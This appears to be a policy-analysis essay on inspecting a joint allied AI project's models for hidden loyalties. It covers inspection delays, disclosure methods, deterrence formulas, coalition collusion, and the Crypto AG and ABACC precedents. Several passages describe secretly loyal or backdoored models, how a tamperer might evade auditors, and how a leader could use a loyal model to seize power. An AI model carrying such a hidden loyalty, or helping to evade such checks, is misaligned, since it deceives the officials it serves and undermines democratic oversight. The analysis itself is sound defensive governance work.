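A single wait of two to four weeks looks tolerable. If the developers had to wait too, four weeks per generation would use up more than half the lead in about two years, unless the rival also had delays. New models may also arrive faster than inspectors can finish. In October, thezvi wrote that Google's newly announced Gemini 4 Carbon appeared to be a large leap over a model only two weeks older.

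MacAskill accepts that a joint project might be more bureaucratic and harder to secure than a purely American one. He replies, in a piece published by Forethought, that combining resources could also give the joint project a larger lead, and so more time to pause. He wants it to pay for training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He admits this would bring AGI sooner, but says he would gladly accept that in exchange for more control over when to stop and start.

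Figures from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the time gained. They put growth in computing power for leading models at about five times a year, and the gain from better methods at about three times, which together make fifteen. If capability depends on the product of the two, multiplying computing power by k puts a project ahead by

12 × ln k / ln 15 months.

A run three times larger then gains about five months, and one ten times larger gains about ten. Either gain would offset many weeks of inspection, but it would come only once, while inspections would recur with every generation.

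It is less clear that allies would make the runs this much larger. If the United States would have invested its 52 per cent of the project's capital anyway, the other eight founders' 15 per cent would increase the budget by 29 per cent and gain the project about five weeks. Selling the 23 per cent set aside for other investors as well would raise the gain to about ten and a half weeks. A threefold or tenfold increase would have to come mostly from merging competing American efforts and securing a larger share of the world's chips. The United States could merge the American efforts without allies, but it needs them more to secure the chips, so the Dutch, Japanese and Korean contributions matter more than the size of their investments.

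More computing power may also produce a smaller lead than the formula implies. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about sixteen times as much AI computing power as China, which should put it a year ahead by the formula. This comparison is rough, because neither country uses all its chips on one model. But copying may partly explain a smaller lead, because a rival that can copy the leader does not have to match its spending.

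Governments should therefore weigh the risk of theft together with delay. If stealing the weights would wipe out a lead of six and a half months, an inspection method that raised the chance of theft by 5 percentage points would shorten the lead by about ten days on average. A method that avoided this risk but took four weeks longer would be the worse choice on these figures, at least for a single model. The comparison would change if training methods were stolen, because the rival could keep using them.

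### Ways to disclose less

Partners could reduce these costs in several ways, each of which leaves them with something to take on trust.

| Method | What the partner must still take on trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on the leading government's premises | That the host's machines show the real model and complete records | Possible now |
| Cleared allied staff in the training team | That they see everything important, and that nobody has recruited them | Familiar from military alliances, but vetting is slow |
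| Automated checks that reveal only a result | That the checking program is sound and ran on the real model | Simple checks are close, complex ones need years of research |
| Protected hardware | The chip's maker, and its resistance to whoever has it in the building | On sale, but not proven against states |
| Inspection after release | That the model does no lasting harm in the meantime | Possible now |

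When inspectors work on the premises, the weights stay in one building, and the inspectors leave with little beyond their conclusions. Scher and Thiergart argued in 2024 that physical access could often replace technology that did not exist yet, and thought interviews and whistleblower programmes would work well too. But high security bans visitors' own devices, so inspectors would use computers belonging to the government they were checking. A technique from arms control would help. The host provides several identical machines, and the inspectors choose one to use and another to take home and dismantle. The host cannot tamper with a machine without risking that the inspectors choose that one to dismantle.

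Allied engineers who worked in the training team every day would notice things that visitors miss, such as an unexplained change of plan. They would cause little delay, since they would watch the work as it happened. They would also create the greatest risk to secrecy, because they would learn the training methods and eventually go home. A reasonable compromise would be to have a few allied staff who can approve changes to the data and weights but not make them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. Governments can investigate people more thoroughly, but British vetting did not stop Klaus Fuchs from passing atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

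An inspector could use automated checks instead of reading the data. The inspector and the leading government would agree on a program that reads everything and gives the inspector only a "pass" or "fail". A thousand such results would total 125 bytes, far too little to smuggle out a model. A well-chosen question can still reveal a secret, such as whether the training data include reports from a particular agent, so both sides would have to approve every question put to the program. Belfield describes a simple version in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run answers late, and the auditor learns only whether the chip was in use.

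Checking for hidden loyalties requires a more complicated judgement, probably by an AI model that both sides trust. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this would be very useful but would depend on favourable advances in AI. Even with a reliable checker, a partner that gets a "fail" without reasons cannot tell a false alarm from a real discovery and has to ask for the access it had agreed to do without. The members should settle in advance what a failed check entitles a partner to see.

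Chips that encrypt their working memory and certify which software they are running could keep each side's secrets from the other. A partner could load confidential tests, the leading government could load the weights, and only the scores would come out. In 2024 RAND's experts agreed that this technology was the most promising next step for protecting weights, but it was not yet ready for routine use. The SL5 draft of March 2026 still finds gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on a separate processor for their protection, and the makers' guarantees exclude physical attacks. That exclusion matters in a joint project because the leading government would have the chips in its own building.

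Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger design, with a secure processor beside each AI chip and an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. They thought engineers could develop and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Allies would still have to check who made the secure processor.

If inspection continues after a model's release, ministries don't have to wait to use it. This can also reduce how much secrecy the leading government loses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some training methods give an advantage for only weeks, though others stay valuable for years. The leading government could hand over fingerprints of its records immediately, so that inspectors could confirm the records hadn't been changed since, and open the records themselves a year later, when many of the methods would be out of date.

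By then, however, a project with a six-month cycle would have built two more generations of models, possibly with the help of a disloyal model. Inspection after release suits a model that drafts correspondence or summarises public documents, because a ministry can easily withdraw it later. It is a poor choice for a model that helps train its successor, because even a few weeks of checking before release would be more useful than complete records a year later.

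## Would the prospect of discovery deter a government?

Inspection takes partners' time and requires them to give up some secrecy, even when their inspectors find nothing. They might still think it worthwhile if the prospect of discovery kept the leading government from planting a hidden loyalty in a shared model.

### When tampering stops paying

Suppose tampering would bring the leading government a gain of G if nobody discovered it and a loss of L if somebody did, both compared with leaving the model alone. If partners discover it in time with probability p, the government can expect

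(1 − p)G − pL.

Tampering doesn't pay when this is below zero, which means when

p > G / (G + L).

| Gain compared with loss | Chance of discovery needed to deter |
|---|---|
| A quarter as large | More than 20% |
| Equal | More than 50% |
| Nine times as large | More than 90% |
| Ninety-nine times as large | More than 99% |

The best auditing tool in the experiments described earlier succeeded 58 per cent of the time. If governments could not evade the tool, that rate would deter one with as much to lose as to gain, but not one in the third row of the table. A joint project would probably move down the table over time, because the gain from tampering grows as the model becomes more capable, and the loss from being caught shrinks as the leading government comes to need its allies less. Inspectors would have to keep improving just to deter as well as they did at the start.

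The formula also treats a government as one person with one set of interests. A president who expects to lose an election, and perhaps to face prosecution afterwards, may have little to lose by tampering, however much discovery would harm his country. The engineers who do the work for him risk losing their careers and going to prison, so they should be easier to deter, but an American president can promise to pardon them for federal crimes.

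Deterrence depends on how likely the tamperer thinks discovery is, and the tamperer may be wrong. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 interview, Davidson imagines a company considering planting a secret loyalty. It doesn't know what tests outsiders will run, which of its employees might look more deeply, or whether it could delete every record of the training data. He thinks that for most of the period in which AI rapidly improves AI, the company might simply conclude that it "seems like you might get caught". A leading government that had helped to write the agreed tests would be more confident of avoiding discovery, unless its partners had kept some of their own tests secret.

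### Discovery in time

The formula assumes that discovery cancels the whole gain. But a model that made allied officials concede too much in trade talks would have paid off as soon as they signed. If the tamperer has already enjoyed a share k of the gain before discovery, the condition becomes

p > G / ((1 − k)G + L).

If a government would lose as much from discovery as it would gain from tampering, and would enjoy half the gain before being discovered, the probability of discovery, p, must exceed two thirds to deter it. If it would enjoy the whole gain before discovery, inspection can deter it only if the loss is larger than the gain.

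The prospect of lasting power weakens deterrence further, because it also removes the loss that discovery would bring. Suppose a leader used a loyal model to take control of the armed forces and then stayed ahead of every rival. No court, voter or ally could punish him after that, so discovery would matter only if it came earlier. If partners had a 5 per cent chance of discovering the loyalty each month, they would have a 26 per cent chance over six months, 46 per cent over a year and 71 per cent over two years. They would need about fourteen months to pass 50 per cent and almost four years to pass 90 per cent. If the leader needed only six months, the monthly chance would have to be 11 per cent for partners to have a 50 per cent chance of discovering the loyalty in time, and 32 per cent for them to have a 90 per cent chance.

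Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its target time for detecting a theft of nuclear material on how long a state would need to turn that material into a bomb. The target is usually one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for those materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A joint AI project would need a similar figure for the time between planting a loyalty in a model and the point of no return. Nobody can estimate that time well, and it would shrink as AI took over more of the research.

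The prospect of late discovery still deters some people. Davidson told AXRP that somebody might invent a new test five years after a company had trained a disloyal model, and run it on stored weights. That should worry a would-be dictator much less than a government that wanted better terms in trade talks, which would still have to deal with its allies in five years. The possibility of a later test is another reason to save copies of the weights, preferably where the leading government cannot delete them.

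### What eight partners add

Suppose each of the eight allies in MacAskill's draft has a 30 per cent chance of finding tampering and, if it finds any, a 50 per cent chance of acting on it. Each ally then has a 15 per cent chance of doing both. If the allies are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them finds the tampering and acts is

1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.5)⁸ = 1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 73%.

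This chance of discovery would deter a government that stands to gain as much from undetected tampering as it would lose if caught, but not one that stands to gain nine times as much as it would lose. Deterring the second government would require a chance of discovery above 90 per cent, which would take fifteen such partners.

This result depends largely on the assumption of independence. If all eight use the same tools on the same records, they will either all find the tampering or all miss it, and the total cannot exceed 30 per cent however many partners join. Their decisions to act may also be correlated, for instance if the smaller allies wait to see what the British government does.

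| Findings | Decisions to act | Chance that at least one ally acts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 73% |
| Independent | All the same | 47% |
| All the same | Independent | 30% |
| All the same | All the same | 15% |

Even the first row applies only if one ally can do enough by itself. If the rules required action by at least four allies, and each relied only on its own findings, the chance that enough of them acted would fall to about 2 per cent. If they searched separately, but the first to find proof showed it to the others and convinced them, the chance would be about 60 per cent. Allies should therefore search separately and then pool the results.

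European intelligence services have long worked in roughly this way. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) describes a secret alliance of Denmark, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, formed in the 1970s. The members exchanged intercepted messages and technical details of other countries' cipher machines, but each did its own decryption so no partner could feed it false material.

### Would a coalition resist a dictator?

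In a note published by Forethought, MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, for two reasons. Each country would fear that the others might disempower it, so the members would insist on checks and balances. And few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader is much less likely to want to be one than a leader chosen at random.

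The second reason is strong if leaders' ambitions are independent. Suppose each of the nine founding leaders has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to rule as a dictator. The chance that at least five do is then about 0.09 per cent, or one in 1,100. But a war or financial crisis that affects all the democracies could make all their leaders more likely to want this. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a crisis that raises each leader's chance to 50 per cent, and that each leader's chance is otherwise low enough to keep the average at 10 per cent. The chance that a majority want to be dictators then rises to about 5 per cent.

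The voting rules weaken the argument further. The United States has 52 per cent of the votes and therefore holds the median vote, so on ordinary decisions the median leader is the American president. The argument works only where governments count equally, as in the requirement that six founders agree to major decisions, or where any member can exercise a right alone, without a vote.

A leader who doesn't want to be a dictator may still do little to stop one. MacAskill's first reason is meant to give leaders a motive to act, and it probably would when the project is founded, because checks are easy to demand then. Later, an ally might fear China or Russia more than it feared Washington, and depend on American troops and the shared model for protection against them. It could reasonably decide that accusing Washington of tampering was more dangerous than the tampering itself.

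Allies might also wait for one another to object first. On AXRP, Davidson summarises a theory of military coups from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, in which officers mainly want to be on the winning side. One common tactic is to gather the top commanders and tell them that everybody present has already agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each takes the others' silence for support. A meeting of the project's board could go the same way. If each ally would speak up only when it expected three others to do so, all eight might suspect the model and say nothing. Sending every inspection report to all members at the same time would help, because each would then know what the others had read.

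The leading government could try to buy some allies' silence with chips, cheaper access or a share of whatever the loyalty brought in. How well this would work depends on how many allies must act together. If the rules required four, buying off five of the eight would remove the danger completely, because only three would be left. If one ally could act alone, those three would still have a 39 per cent chance of finding the tampering and acting.

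An explicit bribe is also risky because it reveals the secret to the ally being bribed. If each ally independently had a 20 per cent chance of reporting the offer, approaching five would give a 67 per cent chance that at least one would report it. General favours are safer for the leading government. An ally that gets chips early, without being told why, may inspect less carefully.

### Crypto AG and the allies who knew

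Intelligence history suggests that some allies would join in the tampering. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) used leaked official histories to show that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in 1970. They rigged its machines so that they could read customers' messages, while friendly governments got secure versions. The Germans were surprised by how few governments the Americans counted as friends. The targets included Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, all NATO members at some point during the operation.

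The customers had the machines in their own buildings, much as a partner might hold the weights of a shared model. Experts could find the flaws, but the engineers who did had no authority to fix them. Two of the company's engineers, Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli, concluded that they could break one machine's code by comparing only 100 characters of encrypted text with the original. Another, Peter Frutiger, apparently repaired the machines in Syria without permission. The company fired him in 1977, after American code-breakers complained that they could no longer read Syrian messages. When Caflisch designed an algorithm that was too strong, executives stopped production after 50 machines and sold those to banks.

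Customers that grew suspicious often did little. According to Miller, Iran had reason to worry from 1986, when President Reagan revealed in a speech that the United States had read Libyan messages, but Iran did not act for six years. Schneier (2020) points out in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that people had long known about the rigging and that only the details were new.

Allied services that learned of the flaws used them. According to Jacobs, the BND gave its partners in the Maximator alliance the technical details of the rigged machines but did not tell them who owned the company. The partners then read the messages of countries that had bought the machines, including Belgium, which did not belong to the alliance. French intelligence and the Germans had tried to buy the company together in 1967.

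One partner's objections did not necessarily protect the target. When Turkey sought new machines from Crypto AG, the Americans wanted to rig them and the Germans refused. The Americans then turned to the Dutch agency responsible for secure communications, which asked the electronics company Philips to make a rigged version of a different machine for Turkey. The agency hid this from the Netherlands' code-breakers for several years. In a joint AI project, an ally's inspectors might likewise be honest while another part of their government helped with the tampering.

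The eight allies in MacAskill's draft were on different sides of this operation. Germany co-owned Crypto for over two decades, and the Netherlands exploited the flaws. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand belonged to the Five Eyes alliance, which could also read Belgian traffic from Crypto's machines. Miller's list of customers includes Japan and South Korea but does not show which customers got rigged machines. A future leading government could divide its partners along the same lines with a model that was loyal to the Five Eyes countries and disloyal to the rest, which would give five of the nine founders a reason to keep quiet.

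The two owners also reacted differently to the same risk of exposure (p in the formula). In the early 1990s the BND decided that exposure had become too likely and sold its share to the CIA, which carried on until 2018. The Germans presumably expected to lose more from exposure, or gain less from continuing. The Americans may have judged correctly, since no ally is known to have imposed a serious penalty on the United States after the full story came out in 2020, although Switzerland opened an investigation.

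Partners in an AI project would be better placed to find tampering than Crypto AG's customers, most of whom did not know that the United States was involved and had no agreed right to inspect the machines. Governments also expect some spying from their allies, but might react more strongly to a model that manipulated their ministers. The case is therefore better evidence of whether allies would collude than of whether they would find the tampering.

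### A loyalty aimed only at rivals at home

An American president who wanted the shared model to help him against Congress and the courts could leave its advice to allied ministries untouched. Allied inspectors would have less reason to look, since their officials would be getting honest answers. His administration could also object that tests about American constitutional crises interfere in domestic affairs.

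Davidson gives allies a reason to look for tampering anyway. He told AXRP that other countries currently benefit from the division of power inside the United States. American companies compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down, and many influential Americans are committed to trade and democracy and think well of countries such as Britain. A dictator could ignore everyone else's interests and force the companies to charge far more. The argument is persuasive, but the harm would come later, and an ally might hope to get a good deal from the new regime. The president's opponents at home would have a more urgent motive to look, which is a good reason for allied inspectors to share their tests with congressional staff.

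Better inspection might also encourage such a leader to act openly. Davidson thinks a head of state is less likely to be caught than a company, because he can claim a legitimate reason for each step. Current law might even let him have military robots programmed to obey the commander in chief. If he openly demanded that the shared model do the same, and had enough votes to change its specification, there would be no hidden change for inspectors to discover.

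### False accusations and disputed evidence

Eight teams of inspectors will raise more false alarms than one. If each team has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm about a clean model, about a third of clean releases will trigger at least one false alarm.

An alarm is also hard to interpret. Suppose the probability of tampering is 10 per cent before any inspection, and each team has a 30 per cent chance of finding tampering if it exists. If one team raises an alarm, the probability of tampering is still only 40 per cent, so an immediate accusation would be wrong more often than right. If a second team then inspects independently and also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 80 per cent. If the other six teams then inspect and find nothing, it falls to 39 per cent.

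False accusations weaken deterrence, because a government that expects punishment anyway has less reason to stay honest. If allies punish an innocent government with probability q, tampering stops paying only when

p > (G + qL) / (G + L).

If each of the eight allies acts on half of its false alarms, q is about 18 per cent. If gain and loss are equal, this raises the threshold from 50 to 59 per cent. The 73 per cent from eight independent partners still exceeds it, but by 14 points instead of 23.

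A careful tamperer would also prepare an innocent explanation. According to Miller, Crypto AG's secret owners required that flaws be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as human error. When Argentina became convinced in 1982 that its machines had exposed its messages during the Falklands War, the company sent a mathematician who knew the secret. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler and assured the Argentines that the main machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying. A leading government could likewise blame a model's pro-American advice on its training data, an explanation that would often be true.

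Allies may be unable to prove even a well-founded suspicion. After reports in 2013 that American intelligence had monitored Chancellor Merkel's phone, German prosecutors opened an investigation but closed it in 2015 because they could not prove the case in court. Germany went on working closely with American intelligence.

Partners could require less proof for a repair than for a penalty. If a second team confirmed an alarm, the project could repeat the suspect stage of training under joint supervision without blaming anyone. That would remove the gain from tampering, but a government that faced no penalty could try again. With a 73 per cent chance of discovery each time, it would have about a 72 per cent chance of escaping discovery at least once in four attempts. Allies cannot dismiss the government that hosts the project as a company can dismiss an employee it catches tampering. They could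 instead agree in advance that a second unexplained change at the same stage brings a penalty, even if nobody can show intent. An honest but careless government would sometimes be penalised, which would at least give it a reason to keep better records.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina later took part in a much more successful arrangement. Argentina and Brazil had built rival nuclear programmes under military rule, partly in secret. After both returned to civilian government, each country's president visited the other's uranium enrichment plant, in 1987 and 1988. In July 1991 the two governments set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Dunlap, in *ABACC to the future*, describes it as the only bilateral nuclear agency of its kind.

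Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones, on behalf of the two countries' joint agency, ABACC. They use a questionnaire about each plant's design to plan the inspections, then compare the plant's records with the material on site. According to NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear security, the system is full-scope, meaning it covers all nuclear material and not just selected plants. It is also cheap, with Nuclear Engineering International putting ABACC's 2010 budget at $4 million. ABACC had carried out 3,000 inspections by 2018.

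Neither Argentina nor Brazil is publicly known to have accused the other of diverting nuclear material. But this is weak evidence that inspection deterred them, because they may not have wanted to cheat. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021), an account by staff of the two countries' joint inspection agency, describes the agency as the result of earlier confidence-building and cooperation. The inspectors probably helped preserve trust that already existed.

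The arrangement also has two advantages that an AI project would lack. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and each country has plants that the other wants to see, so if one refuses an inspection, the other can do the same. In MacAskill's draft, the largest sites and most of the power would belong to one side. Members could restore some balance by moving post-training to an allied country. American inspectors would then need the same rights there as allied inspectors need in the United States.

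Two friendly neighbours might still agree to overlook each other's cheating. A further agreement, signed in December 1991, therefore brought in the IAEA, which inspects the same plants and must reach its own conclusions. The two agencies are not fully independent. The IAEA has adopted ABACC's system for auditing records in their joint audits, so an error in that system could mislead both. Members of an AI project could similarly guard against collusion by bringing in inspectors from a country or organisation outside the coalition, but they would be least willing to show the weights to such outsiders.
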